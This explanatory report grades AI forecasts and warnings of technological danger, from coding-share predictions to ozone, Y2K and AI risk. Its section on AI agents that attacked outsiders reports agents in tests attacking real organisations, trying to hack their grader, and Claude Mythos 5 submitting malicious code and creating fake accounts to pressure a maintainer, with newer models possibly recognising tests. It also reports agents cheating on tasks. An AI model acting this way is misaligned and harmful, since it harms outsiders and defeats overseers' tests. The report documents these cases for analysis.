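| Programmers in general | Survey answers | 47% in 2026 | Missed |

Redwood called it charitable to apply the prediction to Anthropic alone. Amodei was answering a question about everybody's jobs, so the last row is closer to what his audience heard. By that measure, Krishna's 20–30% was too low but closer than Amodei's 90%. For Anthropic alone, Krishna's figure would have been far off.

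The word "writing" is just as ambiguous. Brockman's figure includes code that people and AI wrote together. In a survey by the software company Sonar, programmers estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, which could include a function that a person wrote and AI tidied up. Google counts code as AI-generated once an engineer has approved it. Even where AI types nearly all the code, a person often directs it. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Anthropic also uses a stricter measure, and said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

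People may also be writing as much code as before, even when AI writes a high share of the total. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude had written 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer used to merge in total. The true share is probably well above 80%, since some staff say they no longer write code at all. But the arithmetic shows why Redwood distrusts the share as a measure of automation. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic says counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

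Amodei's 90% forecast is best judged as right about the direction and wrong about the speed. Redwood guessed in October 2025 that Anthropic would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the prediction, instead of within six. The Tauri Group's rule allows an error of 30% of the horizon, which is less than two months for a six-month forecast, so this one failed. The claim about "essentially all" of the code cannot be judged as worded because it includes "may". Without that word, it was true of Cherny in March 2026 but false of his company.

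### Cars, radiologists and machines smarter than people

Other predictions from the industry about AI's abilities and products have clearer deadlines:

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | Tesla will have "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | First rides with no employee in the car in January 2026, in one city | Late by eight years, and only in part |
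| Hinton, late 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years", or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Hospitals employ more radiologists | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" next year | End of 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020, and its service is still far smaller than that | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Taylor graded it "mostly false" | Missed at the deadline |
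| Aidan McLau, AI engineer, 2024 | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Problem in 2025 | End of 2025 | Another AI system solved one in 2026 | Late |
| An anonymous account on X, 2025 | AI will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | End of 2025 | 37.2% at the deadline, 74.2% in November 2026 | Missed, but almost there |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models will work autonomously for "full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take people 12 hours | Met early |

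Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) is the source of the November score. Schrittwieser's verdict depends on the usual measure of a model's work, which is how long a person would need to do it.

Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists "now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would overtake them. He allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended in late 2026. On a narrow reading he was partly right, since in 2020 a Google system outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But reading one kind of scan is a small part of radiologists' work, which also includes deciding which scans a patient needs, carrying out procedures and talking to other doctors. In 2025 Hinton told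 *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, says that the number of radiology jobs has risen by about 20% over the past few years, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), a Chinese article on tech leaders' changing views about jobs. Huang argues that people confuse a job with its tasks. When AI speeds up the reading of scans, a hospital with a queue of patients can treat more of them, so it hires more doctors for the rest of the work. Huang has a commercial interest in reassuring people, and his argument only works where there is a queue. Radiology had one, and a country that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of specialists who take many years to train.

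As with the code forecast, judging Musk's car predictions requires deciding whose product counts. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Musk's first deadline. Tesla, whose cars Musk was selling on the strength of his promise, had not built the technology. His 2019 forecast required Tesla to solve driving in a year and owners and regulators to cooperate.

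Musk's prediction about AI is harder to judge today than it was at the deadline. An AI system that solves a Millennium Problem is smarter than any single human in at least one sense, but Cotra reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found AI agents nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Musk never said which kind of smartness he meant. In 2025 he moved the date and said superintelligence might come that year or, if not, "next year for sure".

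### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to 10–20%. At about the same time, Altman was saying that many jobs would disappear completely, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) article about whether the alarm over jobs was false. Ford CEO Jim Farley expected AI to replace almost half of America's white-collar workers.

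A year later, most of them sounded different. Altman told a banking conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and said his "intuitions were just off", though he thought the risk was still real. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that he later said he regretted making the technology seem "scary". He also dropped a more cheerful forecast from October 2025, when he had said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. By July 2026 he thought people didn't really want one.

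Amodei changed his emphasis more than his forecast. In May 2026 he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can create new demand for workers. In June he said he had issued the warning so that policymakers could prepare, and that lasting unemployment remained possible. Ford hired several hundred engineers, partly because it needed experts to check the work of its automated tools.

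These changes of mind may be sincere, but they also suited the companies' interests. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke, and Tencent Technology lists stock-market plans and public hostility to AI among the likely motives. Critics had earlier accused the same men of exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. If a financial motive is a reason to discount their warnings, it is also a reason to discount their later reassurance.

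US labour data for late 2026 do not show a jobs apocalypse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). About ten million more Americans would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10%.

Companies have blamed AI for relatively few layoffs. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people every month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, which may be inaccurate. A firm in trouble may blame AI instead of its own problems, and a firm that fears bad publicity may not mention AI.

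Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies never hire. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The article covered a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from hiring that didn't happen, which is how entry-level jobs would disappear if Amodei were right. AI is only a possible cause in the study. The decline began in the spring of 2023, before AI agents could do much office work and just after a steep rise in interest rates, so AI can't explain all of it.

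Evidence of AI's effect on entry-level workers is mixed. Goldman estimated in mid-2026 that AI had eliminated a net total of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, with young and entry-level workers worst affected. But researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company LinkUp, who examined 155 million US job advertisements, found no sign that AI had reduced overall hiring by the end of 2025. The share of advertisements aimed at new graduates had risen from 11.7% to 12.6% since late 2022.

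Amodei's warning runs to May 2030, so it can't be fully judged yet, and even then he could point out that he only said "could". Nothing close to what he described had happened by May 2026, the early end of his window. If each job AI removes leaves one more person unemployed, AI would have to remove jobs about fifteen times as fast as Goldman estimates it did in the year to mid-2026 for unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030. That isn't impossible, since AI is improving quickly. His warning about "entry-level white-collar jobs" may never be checked, because no official statistic counts them.

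Altman judges his own predictions to have been good on technology and bad on its social effects. Graders found the same pattern in the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Employers decide how fast AI replaces people, and their decisions depend on customers, managers and the consequences of mistakes as much as on what a model can do.

### The sceptics' record

People who expected AI to stall have done no better, and some have done much worse. Dan Luu, who had found Kurzweil right 7% of the time, also checked the predictions of the most widely cited AI sceptic he knew of, the writer and publicist Ed Zitron. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read the original posts. He removed any that could not be proved false. He also left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse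 or raise a lot more money, because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

Luu judged Zitron wrong on roughly every prediction that had come due. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should have been fired over it. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. Luu estimates that Zitron's wording often implied more than 99.9999% certainty. A single miss at that level of certainty would ruin a forecaster's logarithmic score.

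Zitron's claims about AI's abilities failed just as quickly. The Hacker News commenter simianwords collected several from 2024, including one that he saw "no signs that the transformer-based architecture can do significantly more". (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.) Within the year, companies released models that reason through problems step by step, and later models solved famous problems in mathematics. Luu's grading is better evidence than this collection, because a hostile commenter will naturally pick the worst examples. But the grading is one person's judgement, and Luu says his post almost certainly contains errors. He also plainly can't stand Zitron's writing.

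Zitron is a commentator, but distinguished researchers have made similar mistakes. Yann LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that a system trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly about a year later, so that specific prediction failed. LeCun could reply that a right answer isn't the same as understanding, and his wider view that language models need some other kind of training to grasp the physical world is still in dispute.

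Sceptics do better with narrow claims that have a date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of a fixed list of tasks by the end of the year. This was the only one of the 12 predictions that Taylor marked plainly right. Marcus had agreed the list beforehand with Miles Brundage, a more optimistic former OpenAI researcher, which left little room for dispute about the result.

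Even researchers who expect rapid progress have underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple story game. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing mathematical research good enough for a top journal. If her probabilities were right, AI would on average do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, so they were holding up well. But she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

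### How far off each side was

Technology leaders and AI enthusiasts mostly predicted events too early, and the size of the error depended on the kind of prediction. When they were wrong about what AI software could do within a year or so, the event tended to take 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as they had predicted. AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, also expected progress too soon. It predicted a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Errors were much larger for predictions about machines in the physical world. Tesla took about five times as long as Musk had predicted to offer even a few rides without a person in charge. Forecasts of mass unemployment have the largest errors so far, since the data don't yet show the effect.

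These figures describe the forecasts that were wrong. Schrittwieser was wrong in the other direction, because the models arrived sooner than he expected. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is respectable for a forecast about 2030, but it would excuse almost any error in a six-month forecast.

Sceptics mostly erred by saying that something would never happen, or that progress had already stopped. Events usually contradicted these claims within a year or two. The errors are hard to measure because "never" has no date, but where the numbers can be compared, the sceptics' were too low. Krishna's estimate of 20–30% was about half of what developers reported 18 months later. Zitron thought one of Gemini's targets was absurd, and Gemini exceeded it by half. So far, sceptics have been much more accurate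 about unemployment than about what AI can do.

### Predictions still open

Several well-known predictions come due soon, and others have years to run:

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | 31 December 2026 |
| Marcus, 2025 | Home robots will be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
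| François Chollet, AI researcher, 2025 | The AI bubble will burst in 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may be 6–12 months from doing most or all software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI, or human-level AI, will "probably" arrive during Trump's term | January 2029 |
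| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel laureates, able to do any remote work, in two to four years | March 2029 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can invent a theory like relativity, in three to five years | 2030 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | May 2030 |
| Guive Assadi, 2025 | Less than a 30% chance that US unemployment exceeds 10% for six months | 2030 |
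| Andrew Ng, AI researcher, 2025 | AI that can do any intellectual task is "still decades away or longer" | 2045 at the earliest |

*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reports that an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026. Chollet never set a threshold for what counts as a bubble bursting, so whether his prediction came true is open to argument.

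Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has already begun to slip, since Amodei's January 2026 estimate of one or two years extends the window to January 2028. Redwood worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the forecast turned out wrong. The company will be able to dispute whether it was wrong, because its definition of powerful AI requires abilities that match Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines" but specifies no test.

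Amodei's version from March 2025 is easier to score because he gave it a probability of "maybe 70 or 80 percent". His Brier score, where lower is better, will be between 0.04 and 0.09 if such models exist by March 2029, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if they don't. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 in either case.

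## How past warnings of technological danger turned out

Warnings of harm need a separate track record from predictions of progress, because people act on warnings and a disaster that never came may have been prevented. Few people try to stop a computer from learning to write code, so when a prediction of such progress misses its date, the forecaster was simply wrong.

### Ozone, 1974

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on land from the sun's ultraviolet light. Their work took only four months because other scientists had already published the data (Schummer 2020, *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere, where almost nothing removes them, and drift slowly up into the stratosphere.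 Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Other chemists could test each step without waiting for ozone loss.

According to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed to voluntary limits a year later. In 1985 British scientists reported heavy ozone loss over Antarctica. In 1987, thirteen years after the original warning about ozone loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to the phase-out of CFCs.

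Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had acted and CFC production had grown by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The real loss, averaged over the globe, has been a few per cent. The 3% growth rate is a guess, but a cautious one, since production had been growing by 12–17% a year before the warning.

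The size of the Antarctic ozone hole still varies with the weather. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, ranked the 2026 hole seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

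The evidence that action to protect the ozone layer prevented a disaster is about as strong as such evidence gets. Part of the harm arrived before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and the chemicals then declined as the treaty intended. Molina and Rowland did not predict the worst local damage, the Antarctic ozone hole, because their theory did not include the reactions on polar ice clouds that cause it.

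### Famine, 1968

*The Population Bomb*, by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, opened with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people that decade, but the world's death rate fell.

Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that no programme could prevent the famine, so his defenders can't credit the warning with preventing it. The main remedy was high-yielding wheat, not the population control he wanted, which could have done little about food supplies within a decade. India imported 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding Mexican wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book appeared, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

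Ehrlich later argued that critics had mistaken the book's scenarios for predictions. This defence is fair for the scenarios, which he had labelled as such, but not for the opening forecast. Fear of overpopulation, which he shared and spread, also did harm. In 1976 India's government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure.

### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned of widespread failures and severe economic damage, and some people expected civilisation to collapse. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites estimates of up to $500 billion.

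The Australian economist John Quiggin compared countries that had spent heavily on preparing for the Y2K bug with countries that had not. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A quasi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. 1 January 2000 passed quietly in both Italy and Australia.

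Defenders of the Y2K spending replied that Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin thinks this absurd for a rich country, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. Another reply is that laggards copied the leaders' repairs. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have waited and copied them too. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) makes a better objection: large companies in Italy and Spain did do the work, even though their governments were less active in public. Quiggin's comparison is therefore a better measure of government effort than of bank effort. Software suppliers also sold the same repaired products everywhere.

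The stronger evidence comes from within the countries that spent heavily, where many small businesses and schools did nothing to prepare and had few problems when they reopened in January. Over 70% of American companies had already run into date errors before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them. The flaw was real, and some repairs to critical systems were surely worthwhile, but the warning of a cascade of failures was a false alarm. Quiggin was defending his own forecast when he argued this in 2005, but he had made that forecast publicly in 1999, before the outcome was known.

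Quiggin blames incentives more than lobbying. A manager who checked every machine ran little risk, because a quiet January would look like success. But a manager who proposed fixing faults as they appeared would take the blame for any failure. In a later account, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory afterwards.

### Self-replicating technologies, 2000

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a bomb explodes once but an engineered organism or a tiny robot might copy itself. He added that small groups could use these technologies without rare materials or large factories. Joy asked scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a step he called "relinquishment".

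Governments did nearly the opposite. The United States launched a national nanotechnology programme the same year. Nobody has built a self-replicating nanorobot. In 2004 Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous in his writing, co-wrote a paper that argued manufacturers would not need one.

In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," Bill Joy proposed giving up research on technologies he considered too dangerous. The research continued, and 26 years have passed without a disaster, so his remedy was not urgent in 2000. This is much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because no one has yet built the machines he feared. The main date in the essay was 2030, when he expected computers to be powerful enough for robots to rival people. His warning about nanotechnology looks exaggerated, but it is too early to judge his warning about intelligent machines.

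### The European review of false alarms

Joy and Ehrlich are famous partly because people still argue about them, so these four cases can't show how often warnings are false. The European Environment Agency published a larger collection, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume contains only cases in which early warnings existed and nobody acted in time. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

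The second volume includes a review of claimed false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature on health and the environment and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They judged only four to be genuine:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a crop disease that did not return.
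- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States decided to require warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials believed caused cancer.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs.

In the swine flu case, officials had reasoned sensibly from a base rate. A new strain had infected a dozen soldiers and killed one, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the programme caused some deaths.

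Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their definition makes false alarms rare. A case counts as one only if regulators acted and scientists later had high confidence that the activity was safe. About a third of the 88 cases were undecided, and it is very hard to prove that a chemical is safe. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had declared only one substance "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Counting only the four false alarms and the third of cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be real risks raises the share of false alarms from 5% to about 12%.

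The review counts only cases in which regulators acted, so it also excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so the review lists this as an "unregulated alarm", although the claim was false and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Someone deciding whether to believe a public warning would want to count it.

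Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling highly uncertain risks "real". One of his examples is treating deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values. Accepting his criticism would move some cases from "real" to "undecided", but would not by itself make them false alarms.

The choice of cases limits what both volumes can show. The first works back from disasters, which favours anyone who gave a warning. The second starts from published complaints about over-regulation, so it shows only how often such complaints are justified. Neither method finds warnings that people ignored and forgot, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false.

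### Grading the warnings about AI

Several warnings made since 2018 can now be compared with what happened. The table gives a verdict on whether each danger arrived when the speaker said or implied it would, and on how much harm it has done so far.

| Warning | Timing | Harm by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text generators will spread fakes and spam (OpenAI, 2019) | Late by several years | Smaller than warned |
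| Deepfakes will disrupt elections (many speakers, before the votes of 2024) | Late | Smaller than warned |
| AI will become superhuman at persuasion (Altman, 2023) | About as he expected | Undecided |
| AI will make cyberattacks easier (report by researchers, 2018) | Attacks late, skills earlier than forecasters expected | Smaller than warned |
| AI will help many more people make biological weapons (Amodei, 2023) | Undecided | No known attack |
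| Machines will act against their makers' wishes (Wiener, 1960, and many since) | No date to judge | Real, but little damage |

### Text generators and the 2023 pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". The delay probably did not prevent much harm, since two graduate students had released a replica of the full model in August and it caused no visible harm.

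The warning fits later models better. In October 2026 arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv, October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". OpenAI expected a flood of machine-written text like this, but most of it is weak rather than deceptive.

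In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. It phrased its most alarming claims as questions, such as whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", so nobody can score them as forecasts. No major laboratory paused. Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated his own AI company in March. The six months passed without a disaster, and the incidents that now worry Amodei came more than three years later.

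Amodei now thinks that the pause made little sense. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, and he compares looking for signs of danger in them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

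Amodei is probably right about the research, though he exaggerates a little, since GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get help with a task meant to keep machines out, in a test that OpenAI described in March 2023. His argument is weaker on the letter's other purpose, which was to give companies and governments time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. That work did not need a dangerous model, and Amodei proposed something similar in September 2026. Anthropic released its first Claude model the same month as the letter, so he is judging a pause that would have held back his own company.

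### Deepfakes and persuasion

In January 2024, with elections due that year in dozens of countries, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked false information as the most severe risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Some AI fakes did appear, including a phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024.

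Use grew quickly after that. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). The 2024 total was therefore at most about $60,000. Much of the new spending went on substitutes for stock footage, but one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that more than 70% of the 220 AI-made videos that one research project found carried no disclosure. These figures measure how much AI material voters saw, but it is still unclear whether that material changed many votes.

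Altman wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) largely supports his forecast. AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

The usual worry about AI persuasion is that a chatbot will change its users' opinions without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued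 openly. One point could still decide a close election if a company did this to most voters and the effect lasted.

OpenAI made its own record harder to check when it dropped persuasion from its risk ratings in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts of the company's ratings for 2025. The median forecast was a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high, but nobody could score the question after OpenAI dropped the category.

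### Cyberattacks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, considered threats that were plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper and more precisely targeted. By 2023 criminals were using chatbots to write fraudulent emails, but the first large attack carried out mostly by AI came in 2025, about two years after the five-year period ended. Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its models against about 30 companies and government agencies.

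AI models then improved at the skills used in such attacks faster than forecasters expected. Forecasters whose predictions Epoch AI reviewed expected the best model to solve 62% of the tasks on a test of professional hacking problems by the end of 2025, but it solved 82%. Most of them expected AI to progress quickly, so the underestimate did not come mainly from sceptics.

Damage has been smaller than the warnings suggested. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026)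 reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers but had not exploited the flaws on a mass scale. The quick response may have prevented mass attacks, but that explanation fails if sites that installed the fixes late also escaped.

In the largest theft of the year, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) that the other steps in the attack needed no AI. Brundage and his colleagues had also foreseen this kind of hijacking, since they expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.

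### Biological weapons

In July 2023, Amodei gave the US Senate an unusually clear warning. He said that extrapolating from existing systems suggested a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would fill in the missing pieces for people who wanted to carry out large biological attacks, enabling many more of them to do so. That period ended in July 2026.

The best direct test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology is a trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Novices with AI did get further through some procedures. Both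 groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching.

Tests on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Together, the two studies suggest that models of that period gave novices much of the knowledge but few of the practical skills.

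Companies raised their own risk ratings sooner than forecasters had predicted. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks to "high" during 2025, and it did. A high rating partly reflects caution, since a company may raise it when it cannot rule out the danger. ABC7 Los Angeles reported that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had blocked research on its models that could have led to biological weapons.

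There has been no known large biological attack carried out with AI's help. But Amodei's warning is still undecided, because he warned only of a "risk" that AI would enable such attacks. Very few people want to carry one out, so there might have been none even if AI had made them possible for many more people in early 2026. The laboratory trial does not settle the question either, because the models it tested were a year old by the end of the period his warning covered. A listener who expected an attack by now was wrong.

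### AI agents that attacked outsiders

Wiener warned that machines might escape their makers' control, but for decades the evidence for this came mostly from games and simulations. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked real organisations, and in early August Meta disclosed a similar case. According to Amodei, agents in the attack on Hugging Face also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them.

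One reply is that the agents mistook the real world for part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was able to check this after an incident in July. During one of its tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

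Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognising tests.

These incidents settle part of the old argument by showing that capable systems sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. They are much weaker evidence for the warnings of extinction, because testers had switched off some safeguards, the damage was small, and people stopped the agents once they noticed.

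How often AI systems misbehave also depends heavily on the model. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's models cheated in 8.0% and 62.8%. The large gap between Google's models suggests that developers can do a good deal about the problem, so whether AI will act against its makers' wishes, as the warning predicts, depends partly on what developers do.

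## Whether AI insiders forecast better than others

People who work on AI know more about it than almost anyone else, but that doesn't show that they forecast it better. A fair test has to ask specialists and outsiders for probabilities on the same questions, then compare their forecasts with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, began the most thorough such test in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

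### The tournament of 2022

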